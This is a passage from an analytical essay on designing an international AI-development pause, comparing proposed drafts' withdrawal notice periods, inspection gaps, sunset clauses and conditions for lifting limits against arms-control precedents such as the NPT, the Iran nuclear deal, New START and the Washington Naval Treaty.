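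A member of the MIRI team conceded part of the objection, admitting to little expertise on withdrawal and little confidence in the particular terms, which negotiators would fight over. They argued that incentives would matter more than the clause. The draft assumes that at least some world leaders already fear superintelligence. Members would get chips to run existing models, while outsiders would get none or would risk having their projects disrupted, so refusing to sign or leaving would look unattractive. MIRI similarly argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter countries that never join.

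This is a good answer for a country that imports its chips, but a poor one for the United States and China, on whose membership the coalition depends. If the United States left, the coalition would lose the companies that design most of the chips, and with them much of its control. China already has its own chip industry. The answer explains why Brazil might join a US–China pause and stay in it, but not why the United States or China would promise to hand over its data centres.

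For those two governments, the argument has to rest on fear of the technology. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone gives up little by promising never to race, and gains something if its rival promises the same. In an assurance game, a harsh exit clause could therefore help both sides. But a government with that belief would stay in the pause without the clause. The clause would matter if a government lost that belief, perhaps after an election, and that government would then have strong reason to keep its chips. If it refused to hand them over, it would face much the same penalties as for racing.

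Article XV would therefore do little to stop a great power from leaving if it had decided to race. It would mainly settle in advance what the remaining parties may treat as a threat. Scher and colleagues come close to this view when they write that leavers would "forgo the right to AI infrastructure" in the eyes of all parties.

They also list measures that would not depend on the leaver's cooperation. Two of them, chips that stop without a licence from the other side and data centres in third countries, resemble the schemes for deterring cheats. They also suggest mutual kill switches, which American and Chinese officials would install in each other's chip clusters so that either country could shut down the other's. A kill switch would work on the day a state left, but a government could also use it during a crisis over Taiwan, as could a hacker who found it, and the damage would be permanent.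 Scher and colleagues left all of these measures out of the draft, and a government that balked at Article XV would surely balk at a kill switch too.

Negotiators could seek milder terms, under which a departing state would keep the chips it had made or bought, return any it had received as a benefit of membership, and accept full inspection until its notice expired. The United States and China could more plausibly sign such terms, but the remaining parties would face a rival with its data centres intact, and their protection would depend on how much warning they got.

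### Four months from data-centre build times

Finke's agreement would put no special duties on a departing party, because he expects a party to leave when it needs to be free of the agreement's limits. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement that used to be far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap, which would put it roughly level with the leading signatories. Because it has only just started to build the data centre, the signatories should have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead.

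Finke takes his figures from the research group Epoch AI. The fastest planned construction time for a frontier data centre of about one gigawatt is 12 months, and the fastest anyone has completed a frontier facility so far is around four months. He chooses the shorter figure and recommends four months' notice. He compares this with 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, about 28% of which have a notice period of roughly four months or less. This suggests governments would find four months normal, but it is not evidence that four months is the right length for AI.

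| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for leaving | Supreme interests | Supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Extra duties during notice | None | Help with certification; remove or disable chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None |
| Position after leaving | Free to develop AI | Open to protective action if it works towards superintelligence | Free to develop AI |

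The four months depend on how high the cap is. Finke assumes a cap of roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. MIRI's cap is much lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 130 of them could complete a run of that size in about three months. They would cost around $4 million at 2025 prices. An outsider could reach MIRI's cap without building a large data centre, and perhaps without anyone noticing. Under a low cap, it would make more sense to estimate how long the outsider would need to reach a dangerous capability, and construction would be only part of that time.

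Finke also assumes that signatories cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's purchases of computing power, and that construction does not get faster. If the parties tracked chip sales well, they would detect the outsider's project before construction began and could accept a longer notice period.

He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. He cites the disputes over exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. But any party to the naval treaty could end it from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason, and Japan did. The treaty therefore better supports a fixed period in which nobody may leave. Leaving out the clause would also mean that the Vienna Convention's default rules apply to withdrawal.

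### Two tests for a notice period

The notice period for withdrawal has to be long enough to protect the parties that stay and short enough to let a party respond to someone outside the agreement, and these aims conflict.

Suppose a government has prepared its exit and, once its notice expires, needs three months to gain a lead large enough to harm the other parties. If the others need six months to get their laboratories working again and start the day they receive the notice, the notice period must be at least three months for them to be ready in time.

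Now suppose an outsider's new data centre surprises a government that has prepared nothing, so it needs six months to restart. It may not begin until its notice expires, so the notice period plus six months must fit within the outsider's construction time. If construction takes 12 months, the notice period can last up to six. If construction takes four months, the government would be two months late even if it could withdraw the same day.

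| Notice | Planned exit: leaver gains a damaging lead in | Others ready by then? | Surprised party: restarted in | In time for a 12-month outsider? | In time for a 4-month outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 3 | No | Month 6 | Yes | No |
| 3 months | Month 6 | Yes, just | Month 9 | Yes | No |
| 4 months | Month 7 | Yes | Month 10 | Yes | No |
| 6 months | Month 9 | Yes | Month 12 | Yes, just | No |
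| 12 months | Month 15 | Yes | Month 18 | No | No |

With these numbers, a notice period of three to six months passes both tests, but only against the slower outsider. No single period can pass both unless the outsider takes at least nine months, because the shortest safe notice is three months and the restart takes six. MIRI's 12-month period protects the parties that stay but is too long to help a party that leaves to respond to either outsider. This is at least consistent with the rest of the MIRI draft, in which the parties would respond to an outsider with sanctions or protective action, and a party that left would have no chips to restart with.

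Finke's four-month notice period fails here against the four-month outsider from which he derived it. It works if a party can prepare while its notice is running and start training on the day it becomes free. A cap on training runs would allow this, since parties could still hire researchers, prepare data and write code. But a government that had planned its exit could use the same months to prepare further. If that cut its time to a damaging lead from three months to one, the others would need at least five months' notice, and the surprised party would again be too late.

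A faster restart would help more than any choice of notice period. If every party could restart in three months, and a leaver still needed three months to gain a damaging lead, the remaining parties would be safe without notice. A party facing the four-month outsider could then give up to one month's notice. But laboratories on standby could also break out of the pause faster, and a leaver on standby might well need less than three months to gain that lead.

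### Inspection while the notice runs

The example assumes that the departing state waits until its notice expires. If it secretly began a training run on the day it gave notice, it would have a damaging lead in month 3, and the others would not be ready until month 6, whether the notice period was three months or twelve. A long notice period therefore gives the others little protection unless inspectors can confirm that the departing state is still complying.

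They would have to confirm this when the state had the least reason to cooperate. A government that has announced its departure has already decided to give up its membership, so the risk of losing it no longer deters cheating. North Korea expelled its inspectors shortly before it declared itself out of the NPT. The agreement could release the other parties at once if the departing state turns inspectors away during the notice period. This would be better than leaving them bound, but in the example they would still need six months to restart, while the departing state would need only three to get ahead.

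The MIRI draft has strong inspection rules, but they leave a gap when a great power is withdrawing. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips in monitored data centres, and MIRI notes that American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run. For a suspicious site elsewhere, a party could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. However, each challenge inspection would need the Executive Council's consensus, and Article XV does not take away a departing member's vote. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it could block an inspection that China had requested on American soil. The United States would still have a general duty to cooperate with certification, but China would have no quick way to enforce it.

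Drafters could close the gap by removing a departing member's vote on inspections of its own territory. They could also lift the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year during the notice period.

### Different notice for different reasons

Because the two tests conflict, drafters could set different notice periods for different reasons for withdrawing. A government that has merely changed its mind faces no deadline, so it could be required to give six months' or a year's notice, which would leave the others a margin if they restart more slowly than expected. A government that can show an outsider is close to catching up could leave much sooner. A victim of a confirmed breach would not need to give notice, because the snapback clause would release it.

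Every government might claim whichever reason had the shortest notice period, much as the United States avoided the INF Treaty's six months by alleging a breach. Someone other than the withdrawing state would therefore have to confirm the facts before a short period applied. Confirmation should be easier when the reason concerns an outsider than for most other reasons, because a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites and uses a lot of electricity. But in the example of the 12-month outsider, a month spent on confirmation would reduce the longest workable notice from six months to five.

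The parties would often not need the short period. An outsider that threatened both the United States and China would give both a reason to raise the cap, and they could agree to do so the same day. A quick individual exit matters when they disagree about the threat, most likely because the outsider is friendly with one of them. A fast-growing programme in a country allied with the United States, for example, would worry Beijing much more than Washington. A panel of only the two parties would then deadlock, so experts whom neither government could overrule alone would need the power to confirm the threat.

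The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, offers a precedent for withdrawal terms that depend on circumstances. It requires 12 months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. A similar rule in an AI pause would stop a government from leaving lawfully when it most wanted a military advantage, although a government fighting for its survival might ignore the rule.

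## Sunset clauses and agreed end conditions

When one party withdraws from a pause, the others have to decide whether to continue without it. The parties can also agree in advance on how the limits will end for all of them. Drafters can do this in four ways, which differ most in what happens if nobody makes a decision.

| Device | How it works | If nobody decides anything |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The limits end on a set date | The limits lapse |
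| Review date | The parties meet to discuss how the agreement is working | The limits continue |
| Renewal vote | The parties decide whether to go on after a fixed term | Depends on the text |
| Relaxation condition | An agreed finding or event loosens or ends the limits | The limits continue |

The default matters because governments are often divided or distracted. Suppose that when a term runs out, the United States and China each have a 70 percent chance of wanting to continue, a 10 percent chance of wanting to stop, and a 20 percent chance of failing to reach a decision at home. If the limits lapse unless both governments renew them, the pause has a 49 percent chance of surviving (0.7 × 0.7). If the limits continue unless one government gives notice, the chance is 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), although neither government's views have changed.

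There is almost no precedent for agreeing on conditions for relaxing a treaty's restrictions. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties signed between 1922 and 2017 and found none with a specific test for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave before then. The available precedents therefore concern expiry dates.

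### The Iran deal's expiry dates

The 2015 nuclear deal had several end dates. The UN's were counted from October 2015, when the deal came into effect, and those for the limits on Iran's nuclear programme were counted from January 2016, when sanctions relief began.

| Date | What was due to end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN embargo on major arms sales to and from Iran |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme |
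| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including the snapback right |
| January 2026 | The limit of 5,060 centrifuges |
| January 2031 | The 3.67 percent ceiling on enrichment |
| January 2036 | Monitoring of centrifuge parts |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

Critics of the deal objected that the limits would expire on fixed dates, however Iran behaved. President Obama conceded in 2015 that Iran's breakout time might shrink almost to zero by the deal's last few years. He argued that the deal gained more than a decade and that some inspections would outlast the limits. An AI pause with a fixed term would face the same objection, since it would end whether or not anyone had learned to build powerful systems safely.

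The dates also influenced when governments used the snapback clause. In August 2020, the United States asked the Security Council to extend the arms embargo, which had two months left. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, and within a week the United States sent the snapback notification that most of the Council refused to accept. The European notice of 28 August 2025 came seven weeks before the right to send one expired. Because the procedure took 30 days, the Europeans had to start by about the middle of September or lose the right. Davenport reports that they had warned for weeks that they would act if inspections and talks had not resumed by the end of August. Russia was also due to take over the Council's presidency in October.

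If the right had lasted longer, France, Germany and the United Kingdom could have kept the threat of snapback while they waited to see whether Iran carried out its September agreement with the inspectors. An extension would also have given them that time, but according to Davenport, the draft Russia circulated on 25 August did not mention Iran's obligations to inspectors.

Part of the problem was that the snapback was due to expire before the limits it enforced. Iran's enrichment ceiling ran until 2031, so for more than five years the Europeans would have had no snapback to enforce it. In an AI pause, the right to respond to a breach should last at least as long as the limits, and somewhat longer if inspectors might discover a violation only after the limits have ended.

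### The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT originally had a term of 25 years. Under Article X, which the United Nations (1995) quotes in its record of the conference, a majority of the parties would then decide whether the treaty would "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it immediately.

Many states without nuclear weapons came to New York in April 1995 worried that an indefinite extension could let the five nuclear powers keep their arsenals for good with little accountability. A group led by Indonesia proposed 25-year periods that would renew automatically unless a majority decided otherwise. By the third week, Canada had collected signatures for an indefinite extension from at least 90 parties, more than half of the total, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

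*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes the deal that led to the treaty's indefinite extension. Indonesia and South Africa tied the extension to stronger five-yearly reviews and a list of principles, which included finishing a nuclear test ban treaty by September 1996 and negotiating a ban on producing material for bombs. A resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction won over the Arab states. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, avoided a divisive vote by asking the parties to agree only that a majority supported indefinite extension. They did, and the treaty was extended on that basis. States have argued since about whether this amounted to consensus and whether the extension depended on the promises that came with it.

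Those promises have a mixed record. Diplomats finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force. They have not concluded the treaty on bomb material, and the Middle East zone does not exist. The states that wanted disarmament had strong leverage because the Non-Proliferation Treaty might not become permanent, but they could use it only once. Under the Indonesian proposal, they would have had another vote in 2020.

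A renewal vote in an AI pause would give leverage to whichever party cared less about keeping the limits. If the United States wanted to renew and China was undecided, China could ask for chips or changes in unrelated policies, and the United States could make its own demands if the positions were reversed. This bargaining can be useful if it is about making the pause safer or fairer, but it is dangerous if each renewal becomes a contest over who needs the pause more.

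### New START runs out

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic nuclear arsenals, is an example of an agreement that lapses by default. It came into force in February 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Its term was ten years, extendable by up to five more. Washington and Moscow agreed to the full five-year extension in 2021, days before the treaty would have expired. After that, they could not prolong it without negotiating a new agreement.

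Relations then collapsed over Ukraine, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. This ended the exchange of data, but Russia said it would respect the limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without a successor. President Trump declined to extend it and called for experts to work on a new and better treaty, and Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

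Only informal reciprocal restraint remained, without inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Satellites can count missile silos and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. Each side could therefore suspect the other of loading more warheads but could not check.

The two countries had faced a similar gap before. The first START treaty expired in December 2009, 14 months before New START came into force. The two presidents promised to keep working in the spirit of the expired treaty. The promise held, but only for that short period, and the governments were already close to agreeing on a replacement. An AI pause that lapsed during a crisis would be closer to the situation in 2026, and the parties might have even less time, since a laboratory can start a training run faster than an army can deploy a new class of missile.

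### The Washington Naval Treaty and Japan's notice

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, had the opposite default. It was to stay in force until 31 December 1936 and, if no party had given notice two years before that date, continue indefinitely (FCDO 1924). Any one of the five could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice.

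Japan objected to being allowed three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Its ambassador's note to Washington, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, says that Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice to end the treaty, so that talks on a replacement could stay friendly. None agreed, and Japan gave notice alone on 29 December 1934, according to the State Department's *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (1934). The treaty ended two years later.

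Japan gave notice two years before this treaty ended, not at the end of a 24-year period, as Finke writes. The treaty had no such period and ended less than 15 years after its signature. Japan's notice came two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Had Japan missed that deadline, it could have given notice in January 1935 and ended the treaty in January 1937. When a treaty continues by default, a government that gives notice late delays its exit only by the length of time it was late.

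The Washington treaty also had a review date and a plan for gradual relaxation. The powers agreed to hold a conference after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments. With some exceptions, they would build no battleships for ten years and then replace old ships on a timetable. Under the American timetable, 15 new ships would be started between 1931 and 1939, one or two each year. But the London Naval Treaty of 1930 put off most of this building until the end of 1936 and expired on the same day as the Washington treaty. In the National Library of New Zealand's copy, the London treaty does not continue by default and only requires the parties to meet in 1935 and write a replacement. At that conference Japan demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and it walked out when the others refused.

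The limits therefore all ended at once. Japan began designing the battleship *Yamato* in 1934, while the treaty was in force, and started building it in November 1937. At about 65,000 tons, it was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. Designing such a ship was legal and hard for outsiders to see, much as preparing data and code for a large training run would be under a compute cap.

The rule that one country's notice ended the treaty for everyone made sense because each fleet's limit depended on the others. The same reasoning would apply to a pause between the United States and China. But in a pause with 100 members, the rule would let even the least important member end the agreement, so drafters would need to reserve that power for the leading AI states.

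### Why a known end date weakens restraint

Parties comply with a pause partly because cheating would lose them the benefits of its remaining years. Those benefits shrink as the end approaches, so parties have less to lose by cheating.

Suppose the two countries earn the scores from the earlier prisoner's dilemma every year (3 each if both pause, 5 for racing alone, 1 each if both race). Suppose also that inspectors detect cheating before the next year starts, that both countries then race for good, and that later points count as much as current ones. A government that cheats gains 2 points this year (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later year in which the pause would otherwise have continued (1 instead of 3). It therefore does at least as well by complying if it expects the pause to last, on average, at least one more year after this one.

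In the last year of a pause that cannot be renewed, neither country risks losing future cooperation by breaking the pause, so both race. Each can foresee this a year earlier, which removes the reason to comply in the second-to-last year too, and the same reasoning works back to the start. Very few people reason that far back, and players in laboratory games of known length usually cooperate until close to the end. Japan also waited until the naval treaty had expired before starting to build *Yamato*. But countries are still tempted to break a pause near its end, and a short head start may be worth more in AI than it was in shipbuilding.

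If a pause can be renewed, the parties can still expect some cooperation after the sunset date. If they decide each year whether to renew, and the probability of renewal is always *r*, the pause has probability *r* of lasting at least one more year, *r*² of lasting at least two, and so on. The expected number of further years is therefore *r* / (1 − *r*), which reaches one when *r* is 50 percent. If two governments decide independently, are equally likely to renew and must both agree, each must be at least 71 percent likely to renew for the expected extension to reach one year.

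With five-year terms, the agreement is weakest in the last year of a term. Each renewal adds five years instead of one, so the expected number of further years is 5*r* / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the probability of renewal. This reaches one when *r* is one in six, or about 17 percent, which requires each government to be only 41 percent likely to renew.

| Length of term | Lowest chance of renewal at which restraint holds | If cheating stays hidden for an extra year | If a head start is worth 4 more points |
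|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 years | 17% | 29% | 38% |
| 10 years | 9% | 17% | 23% |

The last two columns relax the most generous assumptions. If a cheating party races in secret for two years instead of one, or keeps its lead in the race that follows, the parties need much more confidence in renewal. Yearly terms then look fragile, because few governments could be 75 percent sure of what two rivals will decide next year.

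These thresholds favour long terms, but they don't account for governments' reluctance to agree to them. They also apply only to the prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, neither country wants to race alone, so a final year does not by itself tempt either to defect. It can still do harm if each side suspects that the other would prefer to race alone.

An agreement that continues by default has no scheduled last year until a party gives notice of withdrawal. From the day Japan gave notice, everyone knew when the naval limits would end and that Japan did not want to renew them.

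Finke raises two more problems with expiry dates. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing, so the parties may have to limit preparation too, which is harder to police. Lobbyists also know from the date when to concentrate their efforts.

### Jumps when the limits lift

Preparing for the end of a pause becomes dangerous if it lets AI systems improve suddenly when the pause stops. During a pause, chip factories may keep producing and researchers may keep finding better methods. Researchers call this stock of unused chips and methods an overhang. If all the limits ended on one day, developers could use years of chips and ideas in their first training run, and safety researchers would have to deal with several generations of progress at once.

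The evidence for an overhang is stronger for methods than for chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability in language models has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed sevenfold by itself, about two years' worth of progress. Google's researchers trained the first transformers in 2017 on a single machine with eight chips, which a cap on large training runs would not have prevented.

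Some of the past progress depended on large experiments, though, which a pause would make impossible. The MIRI draft would also ban much of the research that produces new methods. Nobody has measured how fast methods improve when laboratories cannot test them at scale, so a factor of three is better understood as a high estimate for a well-run pause than as a forecast.

The evidence on chips is thinner. Gan's model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which would multiply it about a thousandfold in five years. The MIRI draft would track new chips but let factories keep making them, and companies would still want chips to run existing models. But much of the recent investment in data centres has been a bet on training better models, and some of that money would presumably go elsewhere if governments banned that training.

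The usual answer to this problem is to raise the limits gradually. Finke expects the compute cap to rise in steps, and points out that a high enough cap is the same as no agreement. Inspectors stay in place between steps, so the parties can examine each new generation of models before allowing the next. Gradual increases also avoid a single final year in which no party has anything left to lose by breaking the agreement.

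How soon a gradually rising compute cap would let models pass the pre-pause frontier depends on how much training methods improved in the meantime. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. If the cap grew by a factor of 4.5 each year, about the rate at which frontier training grew before, it would take four years to return to that level. But if methods had also improved threefold each year during a five-year pause, a run at the old cap would already match a 2025 run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Permitted models would then pass the 2025 frontier about three months after the increases began. If methods had improved by a factor of only 1.5 each year, passing it would take a little over two years.

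For a low cap, restrictions on research probably do more to prevent a jump than a slow timetable does. The parties could also lower the cap as methods improve. To hold the abilities of permitted models constant against a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut MIRI's cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years. That is below the level at which monitoring of training begins under the draft. Scher and colleagues warn that if methods kept improving for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous.

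A gradual increase in the cap is also hard to reverse. If a new generation of models turned out to be unsafe, the parties could lower the cap again, but they could not be sure that every copy of those models had been deleted.

### Conditions instead of dates

Relaxation conditions try to measure directly whether AI development has become safer, which an end date does not. Finke grades seven ways of ending or loosening a pause against four criteria. *Accuracy* is whether a condition captures the true level of risk, even if companies work hard to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI work hard to keep it from being met. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that it has been met. *Sovereignty* is how much freedom governments keep to change their minds, and *precedent* is whether similar terms have worked before. He ranks the criteria in the order accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability,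 precedent.

| Way of ending or loosening the pause | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
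| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Conditions that a later body specifies | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of these grades seem generous. The incident test gets a medium grade for accuracy, but Finke himself calls the absence of incidents weak evidence, because it would reveal little about models that the pause had kept anyone from building. A group that wanted the pause to continue could also cause incidents on purpose. The test gets a high grade for verifiability, although he notes that people may disagree about whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm.

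A global project would put the most advanced AI development under joint control while everyone else remained under the limits. It would remove the commercial race, but governments would have to create an organisation that might become more powerful than any of them. If the pause could end only once a particular country joined the project, that country could keep the pause in force by staying out.

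"Progress in preparedness" is the only end condition rated high for accuracy. It covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to withstand AI's consequences. It is hard to turn this into a testable treaty condition, and Finke considers several ways to do so.

- A council of experts could estimate the chance that unrestricted development would cause human extinction over, say, 25 years. Governments would then be handing a political judgement to the council, and they might weigh unemployment or rogue systems differently.
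- The council could instead judge specific problems set in advance, like the famous unsolved problems for which mathematicians offer prizes. One candidate is a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements. Many developers regard such proofs as unattainable for powerful models.
- Testers could try to make a model produce harmful output. In a test of safeguards that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. When the developer opened a public challenge, several people found one within five days.
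- Researchers could explain a model's output by listing the concepts it uses internally. Nobody has agreed on how complete such a list would need to be.
- Each government could publish plans for mass unemployment and other shocks.

He recommends none of these and says that none would be enough by itself. A time limit on testing is risky. For example, a model's safeguards could pass a 3,000-hour test and fail soon after release, when far more people are trying to break them.

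### Five years, two more years, or no limit

Finke recommends applying the limits at once, for five years, and choosing the conditions for relaxing them later. During the five years, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. If the parties accepted the conditions, the agreement would move to a second phase in which those conditions governed the limits. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

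Finke takes the idea from the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research without requiring cuts in harmful chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later. Because AI moves much faster than ozone loss did, Finke reverses the order, putting restrictions first and using research to decide when to lift them. The precedent is encouraging on speed, but the ozone negotiators had an easier task, since scientists could measure ozone directly and agree on which chemicals destroyed it.

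The scheme's weakness is that the pause ends by default. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension, and the pause would end without anyone breaking a rule or claiming an emergency. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could approve the conditions. That would stop a minor member from blocking them, but would not help if the United States and China disagreed.

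The endgame problem is acute in the two-year extension. In its final year, a country would comply only if it saw a good enough chance of a last-minute agreement on end conditions. With the same payoffs as before, and if the agreed conditions would keep the limits in place for another five years, that chance has to be at least 20 percent. After seven years of failing to agree, the chance might well be lower.

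Scher and colleagues chose an unlimited term for the MIRI draft. They argue that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary but that leaders could end sooner. A review conference would meet every three years, but the limits would continue whatever it concluded.

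The strongest challenge to a long pause is that AI could speed up its own safety research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might be unable to solve the safety problem, that stronger ones would be more dangerous to use, and that no company has published a detailed plan for using AI this way. Critics of the MIRI draft add that its ban on AI research would also slow safety work, so the pause could delay the progress that is supposed to end it. The draft makes exceptions for safe activities, but its drafters have not worked out in detail how to separate safety research from capability research.

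The MIRI draft suggests possible conditions for lifting the limits, including a field of alignment research with a record of success over several years, a consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. These are suggestions in the paper's main text, not terms of the agreement. Under the articles, lifting the limits would take an amendment, which needs the consensus of the Executive Council. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the pause in force, even if the other thought the conditions had been met.

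In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposed a simpler test. Its statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. Fortune (2025) described it as a call for the leading laboratories to stop pursuing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it that autumn, according to the 2026 version of the MIRI paper by Scher and colleagues. The ban would cover only superintelligence, not all frontier AI, so it is narrower than a compute cap.

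| | Finke | Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Five years, perhaps two more | Unlimited | No date |
| What should happen before limits lift | The parties accept conditions from a new body, and someone finds them met | Suggested: proven alignment methods, misuse controls, a global project | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Who decides | The parties | The Executive Council, by consensus | Not specified |
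| If the parties cannot agree | The limits lapse | The limits continue | The ban continues |

The statement's first condition resembles Finke's expert council and leaves the same questions open. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Somebody would have to specify whether a fall to 20 percent or to 5 percent would count as consensus. Many of the people best qualified to judge work for companies that would profit from a favourable answer. Finke proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about which risks matter and which methods might address them. He expects contradictory answers at first, but the survey would at least show how far apart the two groups are.

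Public support is a different sort of test because it concerns who is entitled to accept the risk. It may be the right condition in principle, but it is difficult to apply across borders. American polls could measure opinion, though the results would shift with the news. The Chinese government controls much of what people can read and say about the subject, so outsiders would have no good way to tell support from obedience. If the treaty required public approval in both countries, each government would certify its own people's consent, and the other would have to decide whether to believe it.

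## What happens if important developers never join

Every condition for lifting a pause assumes that the countries with important AI developers have joined the agreement. A country outside it can defeat the pause in two ways, and each requires different clauses.

An important developer that stays out can prevent the pause from starting, or it can catch up once the pause has begun. If China will not sign, the United States has little reason to stop alone, and the same holds in reverse. Finke assumes that some states outside his agreement would have "much less but non-negligible capability to develop frontier AI". Those states are too far behind to deter others from signing, but a pause among the leaders gives them time to catch up. A right to withdraw on notice helps only with the second problem, because it cannot persuade a reluctant country to join.

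Drafters have four main options, and each gives an outsider a different reason to wait.

| Option | Who holds back while the outsider stays out | What the outsider gains by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No obligations until named states join | Nobody | Leverage, if it is on the list |
| An early pause that lapses if others have not joined by a set date | The early parties, until that date | Time to close the gap |
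| A cap that rises as outsiders approach it | The parties, less and less | Room to grow, but not the lead |
| Pressure to join | The parties | Freedom to develop AI, minus the penalties; perhaps better terms later |

### Waiting for named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. Under Article XIV, it comes into force 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The annex lists states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so it includes every country that then seemed able to build a bomb.

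More than 170 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but thirty years after it opened for signature it is still not in force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, pointing out that the United States had never ratified.

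Requiring ratification by a long list of states makes failure likely even when most of them are willing. If each state is 90 percent likely to ratify and decides independently, the chance that all of them ratify is 81 percent for a list of two, 59 percent for five, and about 1 percent for 44. In practice, governments watch each other, which can lower the chance further, since China is widely thought to be waiting for the United States. An AI pause that required only the American and Chinese signatures would avoid most of this problem, but it would start with every other developer outside.

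India shows what a listed state can gain by refusing to join. It objected to being on the list, arguing that the clause was an attempt to force it to join. In May 1998 it tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan did the same within weeks. The United States imposed sanctions on both but had lifted most of them by the end of 2001, and in 2008 it agreed to civilian nuclear trade with India, which had still not joined the treaty.

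Yet nuclear testing has nearly stopped without the treaty. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998. North Korea conducted the last announced test in September 2017.

The 1992 law that began the American moratorium barred tests after September 1996 unless another state tested after that date. India's tests lifted the bar, but the United States did not resume. It had little to gain, because it had already carried out more than a thousand tests and could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The moratoria are therefore weak evidence that an AI pause would hold if outsiders kept training. A laboratory that restarts training gets a better model, so its government would be much more tempted to use a similar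 exit clause.

The moratoria were also under strain in 2026. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then asked officials for proposals on preparing for possible tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied. The treaty's organisation already runs a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six North Korean tests, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspected site until the treaty is in force.

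An AI agreement could do better on this point by starting chip counts and inspections before the limits apply. Signing it would also have some legal effect before then, because under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not become a party. A training run far above the agreed cap would arguably breach this rule, because nobody can undo it.

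### An early pause with a lapse date

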